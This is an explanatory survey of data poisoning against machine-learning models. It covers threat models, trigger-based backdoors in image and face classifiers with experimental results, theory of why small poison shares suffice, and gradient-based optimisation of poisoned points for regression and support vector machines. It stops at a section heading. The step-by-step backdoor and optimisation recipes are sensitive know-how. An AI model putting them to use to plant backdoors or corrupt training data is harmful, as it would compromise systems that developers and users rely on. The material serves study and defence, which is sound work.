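# Data poisoning of fixed training sets: backdoors and optimised attacks

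## What data poisoning is and what the attacker controls

Data poisoning is the manipulation of training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. Suppose a company builds a classifier that names the road sign in a photograph. The company collects 50,000 photographs from the web and from volunteers, labels each one, and trains the classifier on them. Even without access to the company's computers, an outsider can contribute photographs. A few hundred photographs of stop signs labelled "speed limit" may make the classifier confuse the two signs. If the mislabelled signs all carry the same sticker, the classifier may instead do well on ordinary signs and go wrong only on signs with the sticker.

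Training means choosing the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that its predictions disagree as little as possible with the labels. A loss function $L$ assigns a penalty to each prediction, and the training algorithm looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average penalty over a dataset $D$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$:

$$\hat\theta(D) = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

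For neural networks, this problem is generally too hard to solve exactly. The usual approximation is gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The attacker leaves this procedure alone and changes what goes into it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write the poisoned training set as $D' = D \cup D_p$, the clean examples together with a poisoned set. If $p$ is the poisoned share of $D'$, the learner now minimises

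$$(1-p)\cdot(\text{average loss on } D) + p\cdot(\text{average loss on } D_p)$$

At $p = 0.01$ the poison has a hundredth of the weight. If the attacker adds plain mislabelled stop signs, thousands of correctly labelled ones contradict them, and the learner tends to fit the clean majority unless $p$ is large or the attacker chooses the points well. $D$ contains no signs with the sticker, so no clean examples contradict the poisoned ones that have it, and the learner can fit both terms at once.

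### One move, before training

In the offline setting, the attacker commits all of $D_p$ before the learner trains on $D'$, and cannot inspect a half-trained model or replace examples that failed to work. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, note that most research on poisoning has assumed this setting. In the online setting, the model keeps learning as data arrives, and the attacker can add poison between updates. The order of the examples then matters, as Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, and the attacker may care about the damage throughout training, not only at the end. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations with its users and picked up offensive statements from them, is an example of the online setting.

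Poisoning is easy to confuse with evasion, in which the attacker alters an input after the model has been trained on untampered data. A sticker on a sign can fool a classifier this way, but the attacker has to search for a pattern that the classifier misreads. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose any sticker in advance and poison the training data so that the classifier learns to misread signs that carry it.

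The other related attacker is the dishonest contractor. In *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors of this kind, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who outsources all the training to an untrusted firm. Unlike the offline poisoner, such a firm can change the learning rate or write the parameters by hand. But Gu and colleagues made their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set, so their results also bear on the offline setting.

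How poison reaches a dataset depends on how the dataset is built. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, distinguish outsiders who send samples directly to whoever is collecting them from outsiders who put files on the web and wait for a crawler. The second group has much less control. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) assumes an attacker who can publish on the web like anyone else and run publicly released filtering tools, but who does not know which pages the crawler will take. The paper describes this attacker's influence as "indirect and probabilistic". An experimenter who puts $D_p$ straight into the training set counts only the examples that reach it. An attacker on the open web would have to publish more examples than that, and how many more depends on the crawler and the filters.

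### What the attacker wants

Researchers sort poisoning attacks into three types by goal. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy on ordinary inputs. A targeted attack changes the prediction on particular inputs that the attacker never alters, such as a specific photograph of a stop sign. A backdoor attack teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker.

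| Goal | Which predictions go wrong | Does the attacker alter inputs after deployment? | Does a routine accuracy test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | Those on ordinary inputs at large | No | Usually |
| Targeted | Those on a few chosen inputs | No | Rarely |
| Backdoor | Those on inputs with the trigger | Yes, by adding the trigger | Not unless the test set contains the trigger |

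NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning using older terms from computer security. An indiscriminate attack violates availability because it makes the model unusable, while targeted attacks and backdoors violate integrity. NIST also observes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test data. Controlling the test data is extra work for the attacker, since somebody has to physically put the sticker on the sign.

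The word "targeted" has a second meaning in some papers. Gu and colleagues call an attack targeted when the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model should give. Cinà and colleagues call such an attack "error-specific" and use "targeted" only for attacks on particular inputs.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker knows the clean training data, the model and the training algorithm. Hardly anyone outside the company training the model knows all three. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) assumed that the attacker knows the training data. They called this assumption generally unrealistic but kept it because it yields a worst-case analysis. A more plausible attacker gathers similar data, trains a surrogate for the victim's model, designs the poison using the surrogate and hopes that it also works on the victim's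 model.

The sources differ on how reliably attacks transfer from a surrogate to the victim's model. Cinà and colleagues report that attacks transfer with high probability under mild conditions, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) still treats transfer from surrogates as what makes poisoning feasible without inside access. Goldblum and colleagues, however, cite a 2020 benchmark in which one family of targeted attacks proved brittle when the victim's architecture and training settings were unknown. It seems fair to read a white-box success rate as an upper bound and to ask for the surrogate result separately. Cinà and colleagues also include knowledge of the test inputs, which earlier papers had left implicit. An attacker who wants a model to misclassify one particular photograph usually needs that photograph beforehand.

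The changes an attacker can make matter as much as the attacker's knowledge. An attacker may be able to change only labels (label flipping), only inputs, or both. Most backdoor attacks change both, according to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Where the victim assigns the labels, the attacker has to use a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example carries a label that a human checker would accept. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic case, because attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but anti-virus signatures determine each file's label. Many attackers can only insert data because, as Biggio and colleagues remark, an attacker usually cannot edit an existing training database but may well be able to add to it.

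The problem becomes trivial unless there is also a limit on each example, because one point with enormous values can move a linear classifier almost anywhere. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore assume a learner that forces every incoming example into a bounded region.

An attack on spam filters shows how knowledge and permitted changes work together. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked SpamBayes, a filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. Their attacker could write the bodies of emails but not the headers, and every attack email entered the training set with the label "spam". That label was correct, so the emails already meet the definition of a clean-label attack. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score, which works out as

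$$\frac{\text{share of spam containing the word}}{\text{share of spam containing it} + \text{share of legitimate mail containing it}}$$

The attack emails contained large numbers of words that also occur in legitimate mail. Suppose a training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.001/0.011, or about 0.09. If 101 attack emails containing the word are added, it occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.68. The same happens to thousands of other words at once, and legitimate mail starts to look like spam.

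An attacker who knew only the victim's language could do this with a dictionary. An attacker who knew something about one email the victim expected could target that email more narrowly. With 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in a legitimate message changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages. That percentage is rough because only 20 messages were targeted.

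### Counting the poison and measuring its effect

The poison budget is the number of examples that the attacker may add or alter, and the poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set. Interpreting either figure requires knowing the size of the dataset. A budget of 500 examples is half of a dataset of 1,000, 1% of 50,000 and 0.001% of 50 million. A rate that sounds modest can also require far more examples than an attacker could poison. In their table of attacks on image models, Cinà and colleagues class anything up to 10% as a small amount of poison, but 10% of 50 million is 5 million examples.

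The poisoned share of a text dataset also depends on whether one counts documents or tokens (words and similar units of text), so a poisoning rate means little unless the unit is known. In the spam experiment, the 204 attack emails made up 2% of the messages, but they were so long that they contained between six and seven times as many tokens as the whole original dataset. Measured in tokens, about 86 to 88% of the training data was poison. Nelson and colleagues disclosed this and argued that the number of messages is the more visible feature.

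Two measurements describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of attacked test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Its natural baseline is the accuracy of the same model trained on $D$ alone.

A backdoor needs both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. A classifier that labels every photograph "speed limit" has a perfect success rate on stop signs with stickers, but no company would deploy it. An honestly trained classifier has excellent clean accuracy but fails the first requirement, because the sticker doesn't change its predictions. Gu and colleagues' definition of the attack includes both requirements. They assume the customer tests the model on held-out data and rejects it if accuracy falls below a set threshold, so the attacker's model has to pass that test and still misclassify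 images that contain the trigger.

An indiscriminate attack aims to lower clean accuracy, which makes it comparatively easy to notice. A targeted attack on one photograph either works or fails, so researchers repeat the whole procedure over many targets and report the share that worked, as Nelson and colleagues did with their 20 emails.

### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

The company described so far trains its model from scratch, starting from random parameters. Many developers instead start from a model that someone else has pretrained, which means given a long first round of training on a large general dataset. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset for their own task. In such a model, the feature extractor turns a raw input into a list of numbers describing it, and a small final classifier turns those numbers into an answer. Fine-tuning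 may adjust all the parameters, or freeze the feature extractor and train only the final classifier.

Whether a model is fine-tuned or trained from scratch changes the attacker's task. Fine-tuning datasets are small, so a fixed number of poisoned examples makes up a larger share of the data. For example, 500 examples are 10% of a set of 5,000. If the feature extractor stays frozen, the poison can change only the final classifier, but the attacker can often predict how it will change. Goldblum and colleagues consider this threat realistic because most developers start from the same few public models, which an attacker can download and use as surrogates. In training from scratch, the poison and the random starting point both influence the features as they form, so the attacker has to anticipate much more.

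Attackers can also poison pretraining data. Goldblum and colleagues describe attacks of this kind whose effects persist after the victim fine-tunes on clean examples. Large language models go through pretraining, fine-tuning and then training on preferences between answers, and Zhao and colleagues treat each stage as a separate opportunity for attack.

### Origins

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when attackers used fake suspicious traffic to mislead Polygraph, a system that derived signatures of computer worms from network traffic. Nelson and colleagues' spam-filter attack followed in 2008. The organisation in their experiment retrained its filter periodically, perhaps weekly, so an attacker could in principle have watched the results and attacked again. But the experiment measured a single round of poisoning, so it stayed within the offline setting. In 2012 Biggio and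 colleagues used optimisation to compute poisoned points against support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin.

These early attacks mostly aimed to make a classifier useless. Interest shifted to backdoors in 2017, when Gu and colleagues and, independently, a group led by Chen showed that poisoned training data could plant them in neural networks. By then, expensive models built on outside data, and often on outside computers, had replaced cheap ones that people retrained in-house. In 2025 NIST described the literature on defending against backdoors as vast compared with that on other kinds of poisoning.

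## Backdoors made with a trigger pattern

The simplest backdoor attack requires no optimisation and no access to the model. An attacker who wants a company's classifier to read stop signs as speed limits goes through four steps:

1. Choose a trigger, such as a small sticker, and a target label, here "speed limit".
2. Take some photographs of stop signs, paste the sticker into each one, and change the label from "stop" to "speed limit".
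3. Get these photographs into the training set and let the company train as usual.
4. Once the classifier is in use, put the same sticker on a real stop sign.

Every poisoned example has the form $(T(x), t)$, where $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added and $t$ is the target label. Many attackers stamp the trigger on images from several classes. The poisoned images then have little in common except the trigger, so the network has little else to associate with the target label.

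### Why training produces the backdoor

A classifier with two features is enough to show the effect. Let $s$ be the true feature, $+1$ for a speed-limit sign and $-1$ for a stop sign. Let $z$ be 1 if the sign has the sticker and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier computes

$$\text{score} = 2s + wz$$

and answers "speed limit" if the score is positive and "stop" if it is negative. Since $z = 0$ on all clean data, clean signs score $+2$ or $-2$ whatever the value of $w$.

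A poisoned example is a stop sign with the sticker and the label "speed limit". It has $s = -1$ and $z = 1$, so its score is $w - 2$. With the usual logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y \cdot \text{score}})$, where $y$ is $+1$ for "speed limit" and $-1$ for "stop", the slope of the loss in $w$ is

$$-\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,w-2}}$$

on a poisoned example and exactly zero on a clean one. The slope is always negative, so every step of gradient descent raises $w$. Once $w$ exceeds 2, a stop sign with the sticker scores above zero and the classifier calls it a speed limit. Its answers on clean signs have not changed at all.

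The poisoning rate affects only how long this takes. Starting from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 1, $w$ passes 2 after roughly 290 steps if 1% of the examples are poisoned, and roughly 2,900 if 0.1% are. A real learner would also adjust the weight on $s$, but the clean majority keeps that weight positive, and $w$ eventually overtakes it.

The poisoning rate matters more if the learner penalises large weights, as many do. Suppose it adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ to the average loss. The penalty pulls $w$ towards zero, and $w$ settles above 2 only if the rate exceeds $4\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the attacker must poison more than 0.4% of the training set.

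### The first experiments

Gu and colleagues created almost exactly this situation with MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which was dark in every clean image. They ran the attack for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Even in the worst case, the network gave the attacker's answer on all but 0.09% of the images with the pixel, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points from a baseline of 0.5%. In a harder version, the trigger had to turn every digit into the next one up, so the network still had to recognise the digit. That attack worked on more than 99% of images. The attack succeeded with poisoned images making up 10% of the training set, which for MNIST means thousands of images. The researchers also found filters in the networks that were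 dedicated to recognising the trigger, much like the feature $z$.

They then attacked a system that finds and classifies road signs, using a dataset of 8,612 US images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the system classified 90% to 94% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a system without the backdoor. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a company might have noticed if it had tested each class separately. The researchers also tested one real stop sign near their office by sticking a Post-it note on it, and the system classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

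The US sign attack needed only poisoned data. In some of the digit runs, Gu and colleagues also had to adjust training settings, such as the step size, which the dishonest contractor controls, before training converged. Their last experiment requires an attacker who supplies the finished model, because a user downloads the backdoored US system and retrains its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The trigger still lowered the new system's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. The researchers then multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-detecting neurons by 20, which an attacker who only contributes photographs could not do. Accuracy fell to 45.1% on marked signs and 68.3% on clean signs.

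Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who can add images to the training set but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. They attacked a face-recognition network trained from scratch on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, which had an accuracy of 97.83% without poison. Some of their triggers were pictures blended into the face. Blending a trigger picture $k$ into a face image $x$ at strength $\alpha$ gives $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$. The attacker can use a faint trigger in the training images, where somebody might notice it, and a stronger one when attacking the trained model.

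| Trigger | Poisoned images | Strength in training | Strength at test time | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph, with slight noise | 5 | n/a | n/a | 100% | 97.5–97.9% |
| Random pattern over the whole image | 115 | 20% | 20% | 54% | 97.8% |
| Random pattern over the whole image | 115 | 20% | 50% | 97% | 97.8% |
| Cartoon over the whole image | 115 | 2% | 20% | 83% | 97.3% |
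| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 57 | 100% | 100% | about 90% | 97.5–98.0% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium size | 57 | 20% | 100% | over 90% | 97.5–98.0% |
| Black-framed glasses, large | 57 | 20% | 100% | 7% | 97.5–98.0% |

The attack with five images is closer to a targeted attack than to a backdoor, since it makes the network misidentify only one photograph and near copies of it. The others are backdoors that work on any face. The black-framed glasses did poorly, probably because they cover less of the face than the sunglasses, but with 577 poisoned images, all the glasses the researchers tried worked more than 90% of the time.

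Chen and colleagues also attacked a pretrained network in which the victim trained only the final layer. Clean pretraining protected against some triggers more than others. The sunglasses now needed 230 images to reach 93%, and the cartoon needed 1,154, but the random pattern needed only 11 to succeed almost every time.

### Spare capacity

Fifty-seven images out of 600,000 is less than 0.01% of the training set. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) offer a theory of why such a small share can be enough to plant a backdoor. They consider problems with two labels in which some classifier $h^*$ labels every clean input correctly. The learner picks, from a class $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, one that makes the fewest errors on the training set. They define a trigger as any change to an input that leaves its true label the same.

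Their central quantity is memorisation capacity, the largest number of separate sets of inputs whose labels the learner could set freely without disturbing its clean predictions. More exactly, the capacity is at least $k$ if there are $k$ non-overlapping sets of inputs such that, for each of the $2^k$ ways of assigning labels to them, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier that

- gives every set its assigned label, and
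- agrees with $h^*$ on a random clean input with probability 1.

For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those an attacker can produce by adding a trigger to inputs outside the target class. In the two-feature example, stop signs with stickers form such a set. The classifier labels them as stop signs when $w = 0$ and as speed limit signs when $w = 3$, and it classifies clean signs correctly in both cases, so the capacity is at least 1. More generally, if the clean data occupy only $r$ of the $d$ dimensions available to a linear classifier, the capacity is at least $d - r$.

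Manoj and Blum prove that a capacity of at least 1 is both sufficient and necessary for a backdoor. When the capacity is there, the number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker can accept failure, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$, the VC dimension, is a standard measure of how flexible the class is. The number of clean examples does not appear in the formula. The victim can keep adding clean data until the poison is a vanishing share of the whole, and the same number of poisoned examples still works. A capacity of $k$ lets the attacker plant $k$ different triggers at once.

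When the capacity is zero, every classifier that responds to the trigger also gets some clean inputs wrong. Suppose the clean data fill a convex region of the plane, and the learner can separate the two classes only with a straight line through the origin. Any tilt of the line that moves triggered inputs to the other side moves some clean inputs with them. With enough clean examples, the training set will include some of those inputs, and no line will fit both the clean and the poisoned data. Clean data that cover the whole input space don't always guarantee such a conflict, because a more flexible classifier may be able to change its answer at isolated points that clean inputs almost never hit.

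This impossibility result rules out only backdoors that don't reduce clean accuracy at all, but an attacker may accept a loss of a tenth of a percentage point. The positive result assumes a learner that accepts any classifier with no training errors. A penalty on large weights can make the poisoning rate matter again, as in the two-feature example. Manoj and Blum show that, if the trigger is small, a linear learner restricted to small weights can't fit a sufficiently poisoned training set perfectly, which would warn the victim that something is wrong.

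They calculate the capacity only for simple classes such as linear classifiers, so the theory suggests why large neural networks are vulnerable but does not prove it. One of their results for linear classifiers resembles what Chen and colleagues found. With enough unused dimensions, a randomly chosen pattern will usually work as a trigger, even if the attacker has never seen the clean data.

### Kinds of trigger

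A good trigger is rare in clean data and easy for the network to learn. Making a trigger less visible to people usually makes it harder for the network to learn.

**Patches.** A patch is a small, distinct pattern in one part of the image, such as Gu and colleagues' yellow square. Networks learn patches easily, and an attacker can print one and stick it on an object, but anyone who looks at the training images can see it. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that attacks with a fixed trigger became far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance at test time differed from training. This can be a problem for printed patches, because photographing them changes both.

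**Blended images.** Blending spreads a faint picture over the whole image, so there is no single spot for a checker to notice. It also makes the attack less reliable. In the table above, the attack worked only about half the time with the random pattern at 20% strength in both training and use. Blending is also hard to do in the physical world, because the attacker has to alter the entire image that the camera produces.

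**Warping.** In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) bend the image slightly instead of adding anything to it. With 10% of the training images warped and relabelled, their attack succeeded on about 99% of German road signs, and accuracy on clean signs was also about 99%. They also asked 40 people to pick out the altered images from a set of 50 road signs, half of them altered. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of the images with patches and 1.4% of the blended ones.

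The low figure for blending is surprising because Chen and colleagues considered their random pattern hard to notice. But Nguyen and Tran had explained each attack to the participants beforehand, and someone labelling thousands of images without that explanation would probably miss more.

When Nguyen and Tran made the warp too weak, the success rate fell, because the network treated the poisoned images like ordinary labelling mistakes. They also assumed that the attacker controls training, during which they applied other, random warps to a further 20% of the images and kept the correct labels, so that the network would respond only to the chosen warp. The trigger can survive being photographed. When they displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, 96% still produced the attacker's label. However, the attacker had to warp each picture before displaying it, which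 is harder to do with a physical road sign.

**Ordinary objects.** An attacker can set off the backdoor without arousing suspicion, just by wearing sunglasses or a scarf. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) lists other natural triggers that researchers have tried, including shop-bought T-shirts, facial features and reflections of light. But such objects also appear in clean data. If the training set already contains correctly labelled people in the same sunglasses, their labels conflict with the poisoned ones. Other people might also set off the backdoor by accident, although different pairs of glasses never did in Chen and colleagues' tests.

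### Triggers in front of a camera

Chen and colleagues tested real glasses on five friends, photographing each from five angles. They found that the poison had to include real photographs as well as edited ones. With 40 poisoned images, the attack using real sunglasses worked every time for two of the five people. For the other three, it sometimes failed even with 200 images, and reading glasses worked less well than sunglasses.

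Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a larger test with 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers and seven objects. They fine-tuned three pretrained face-recognition networks at a poisoning rate of 25%, which was only about 140 poisoned photographs because the dataset was small. Coloured dots, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos and a bandana all worked at least 94% of the time on every network. White tape worked between 81% and 98% of the time.

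Earrings worked as triggers only 58% to 85% of the time and also reduced clean accuracy, in one network to 63%. They did worse because they sit away from the middle of the face, which face-recognition networks mostly rely on. When the researchers edited the photographs to move the sunglasses off the face, the sunglasses' success rate fell from 99% to 81%. Blurring, compression and noise did little to stop the larger triggers, even when these defences noticeably reduced accuracy on clean photographs.

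Wenger and colleagues also found that an attacker could digitally paste sunglasses or a bandana into the training images and later activate the backdoor with the real object. This seems to conflict with the result of Chen and colleagues, who needed real photographs. The poisoning rate may explain the difference, since it went up to 40% in this test, whereas Chen and colleagues added at most 200 images to hundreds of thousands. Wenger and colleagues also rotated and shifted their training images, which may have helped the networks recognise triggers in slightly different positions.

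Taking suitable photographs still takes a lot of work. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) automates the process. A language model suggests objects that would look natural in the scenes, an image generator adds them, and a third model checks the result. The paper reports that these triggers withstand visual distortion and work in physical scenes.

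### Recent work on image backdoors

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, still describe dataset poisoning as the most intensively studied way to plant a backdoor in an image model. They also report that physical triggers can be highly effective, but that their success depends on placement, viewpoint and image quality. Researchers have extended the attack beyond classification. For example, a trigger can make a system that locates objects omit one from its output. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, demonstrates backdoors in models that describe images or answer questions about them.

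In some newer attacks, a generator network produces a different trigger for every image, which defeats many detection methods that look for a single reusable pattern. According to Abbasi and colleagues, many older defences work against patches but are less effective against these triggers.

The original method is still a common test case. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests backdoors using a small white square in the corner of the image, at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The lowest rate is about 500 times the share that Chen and colleagues needed for their sunglasses trigger. Tests at such rates can show whether a model learns a backdoor, but not how few poisoned images an attacker would need.

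## Choosing poisoned points by optimisation

Unlike backdoor poison, poison meant to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs has to counteract the effect of the clean examples. Most examples an attacker might add would barely change the model, so finding the few that would change it substantially is an optimisation problem.

### Training inside the attacker's problem

The attacker looks for the poisoned set that does the most damage after training:

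$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{S}} \; L_{\text{val}}\big(\hat\theta(D_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta(D_p) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D \cup D_p} L(f_\theta(x), y)$$

$D$ and $D_p$ are the clean and poisoned sets, as before. $\mathcal{S}$ contains every poisoned set that the attacker could submit, so it encodes the poison budget and any limit on each example. $\hat\theta(D_p)$ denotes the parameters learned by training on both sets together. $L_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on a validation set of ordinary inputs that the attacker holds out to measure the damage.

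This is a bilevel problem because the learner's minimisation is a constraint on the attacker's maximisation. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $L_{\text{val}}$ with a measure of how strongly the model gives the wrong answer on the chosen input.

The poison affects $L_{\text{val}}$ only through $\hat\theta$, and there is usually no formula for $\hat\theta$, so the attacker has to train a model on each candidate to score it. Suppose the poison is a single MNIST digit of 784 pixels. Nudging each pixel in turn to see which changes help would take 785 training runs, including one for the unchanged image, and would show the attacker only which way to take one small step. Evasion is easier because the model stays fixed while the attacker searches, a contrast that *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) also draws. Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, according to *Using Machine Teaching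 to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015), so no known efficient method solves all of them.

### A gradient from a single training run

For some learners, calculus can replace most of these runs. Consider one poisoned example with a fixed label, so that only its input $x_p$ remains to choose. Let $J(\theta, x_p)$ be the total training loss on the clean examples and this one. Training ends at the bottom of $J$, where its gradient is zero:

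$$\nabla_\theta J(\hat\theta(x_p),\, x_p) = 0$$

This equation holds for every $x_p$. If the attacker moves the poison slightly, the learner's parameters shift by just enough to bring the gradient back to zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_p$ therefore gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_p} + \nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta J = 0 \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_p} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta J$$

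This step is called implicit differentiation because it gives the derivative of $\hat\theta$ without requiring a formula for $\hat\theta$. The mixed second derivative $\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta J$ measures how the poisoned point's contribution to the training-loss gradient changes as the point moves. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ with respect to the parameters, and it describes how sharply the training loss curves around the optimum. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, the gradient from the other examples changes little as the parameters move, so a small change in the poisoned point's contribution moves the optimum a long way.

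The chain rule then gives the slope that the attacker needs:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{val}}}{dx_p} = -\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta J$$

The attacker can now compute the slopes for all 784 pixels from one trained model. They then move the poisoned point slightly uphill, retrain the model, compute new slopes and repeat.

The derivation requires a twice-differentiable loss with an invertible Hessian. The loss must also have a single optimum that training reaches, since otherwise $\hat\theta(x_p)$ is not a well-defined function. Linear regression on suitable data meets these conditions, as does logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

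### A worked example

Take ten identical clean points with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and a model $y = \theta x$ that the learner fits by least squares. On clean data, $\theta = 1$ and every prediction is right. The attacker may add one point with $y = -1$ and any $x$ between 0 and 3. With half the squared error as the loss,

$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[10(\theta - 1)^2 + (\theta x + 1)^2\right]$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $\theta$ to zero gives

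$$\hat\theta = \frac{10 - x}{10 + x^2}$$

This learner has a formula for $\hat\theta$, so we can check the implicit gradient against it. The Hessian is $10 + x^2$ and the mixed second derivative is $2\theta x + 1$. At $x = 1$, where $\hat\theta = 9/11$, these are 11 and 29/11. The slope is therefore $-(29/11)/11$, or about $-0.24$, and differentiating the formula directly gives the same number.

| Poison at $x$ | Learned $\theta$ | Slope of $\theta$ | Squared error on clean points |
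|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 | −0.24 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.57 | −0.23 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.37 | −0.17 | 0.40 |

The poison at $x = 1$ is an ordinary label flip, an eleventh copy of the clean point with the wrong label. Moving it to $x = 3$ makes the error about twelve times as large, because a point far from the others has more leverage over the fitted line.

Gradient ascent would never move if it started at $x = 0$, because the model still fits the clean points perfectly there, so the validation error is at its minimum and its slope is zero. Starting from $x = 1$, it climbs steadily to the limit at 3. Without that limit, the attacker's best choice would be about 20.5, where $\theta$ falls slightly below zero. A victim who plotted the data would notice that point at once, and would probably notice the one at 3 as well. Attackers who expect an outlier filter add a constraint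 that keeps the poison close to the clean data.

### Support vector machines

Biggio and colleagues applied this method to support vector machines in 2012. A support vector machine computes a score for each input and predicts a class from the score's sign. Its hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y \cdot \text{score})$, is zero once an example is on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in size. The trained score function is a weighted sum over training examples:

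$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i, x) + b$$

$K$ measures the similarity of two inputs, and in the linear case it is their dot product. Each weight $\alpha_i$ lies between 0 and a cap $C$. Examples on the correct side and beyond the margin have weight 0 and don't affect the result. Those exactly on the margin, where the score has absolute value 1, have weights in between, and those that violate the margin have weight $C$. The examples with non-zero weights are the support vectors.

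The attack has four steps:

1. Copy a training example from the class under attack and flip its label.
2. Retrain with this example included, and compute how the hinge loss on the validation set would change as the example moves.
3. Move the example a small, fixed distance in the direction that raises this loss fastest.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising noticeably.

The gradient in step 2 comes from the conditions for an optimal solution. When the poisoned point moves slightly, the weights and $b$ adjust so that the examples on the margin stay on it. This gives a system of linear equations, whose solution is the rate at which each weight changes.

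The equations hold only while no example moves from one group to another. If an example leaves the margin, the set of support vectors changes and the slope can jump. Biggio and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate how far the poison could move before this happened, so they took many tiny steps and updated the solution after each. The choice of starting point keeps the search from stalling. The poison's weight multiplies the whole gradient, so if the machine classifies the poison correctly and outside the margin, the weight drops to 0 and so does the gradient.

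They first attacked a two-dimensional problem with 25 training points per class, where they could also map the damage by placing the poison at every position on a grid and retraining each time. They compared this map with the attack's path. The map had several peaks, but gradient ascent found a good one. With a linear machine, the loss kept growing as the point moved outwards, so the attack ended in a corner of the permitted region, like the poison at $x = 3$ above.

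The main experiment used pairs of MNIST digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. Each linear machine trained on 100 images, and the attacker used another 500 for validation. In the individual runs the researchers showed, one poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The flipped label accounted for only part of this, since the error kept rising as the attack altered the image. Adding more poisoned images one at a time raised the error further, though the results varied a lot between runs.

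A single image did so much damage partly because the training sets were tiny. With only 100 examples, a linear classifier with 784 inputs is only weakly constrained by clean data in many directions. One poisoned image among thousands would probably do much less damage. The poisoned images also looked odd. The lower part of a 7 straightened towards a 1, and a 4 gained a ring of noise resembling a 0.

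Biggio and colleagues list further limits. Their attacker has to control the poisoned example's label. The attack also produces only a list of numbers, which the attacker has to turn into a real object. This is easy when the numbers are pixel values, but harder for a spam filter, because the attacker has to write an email whose features match the list.

### A general recipe for convex learners

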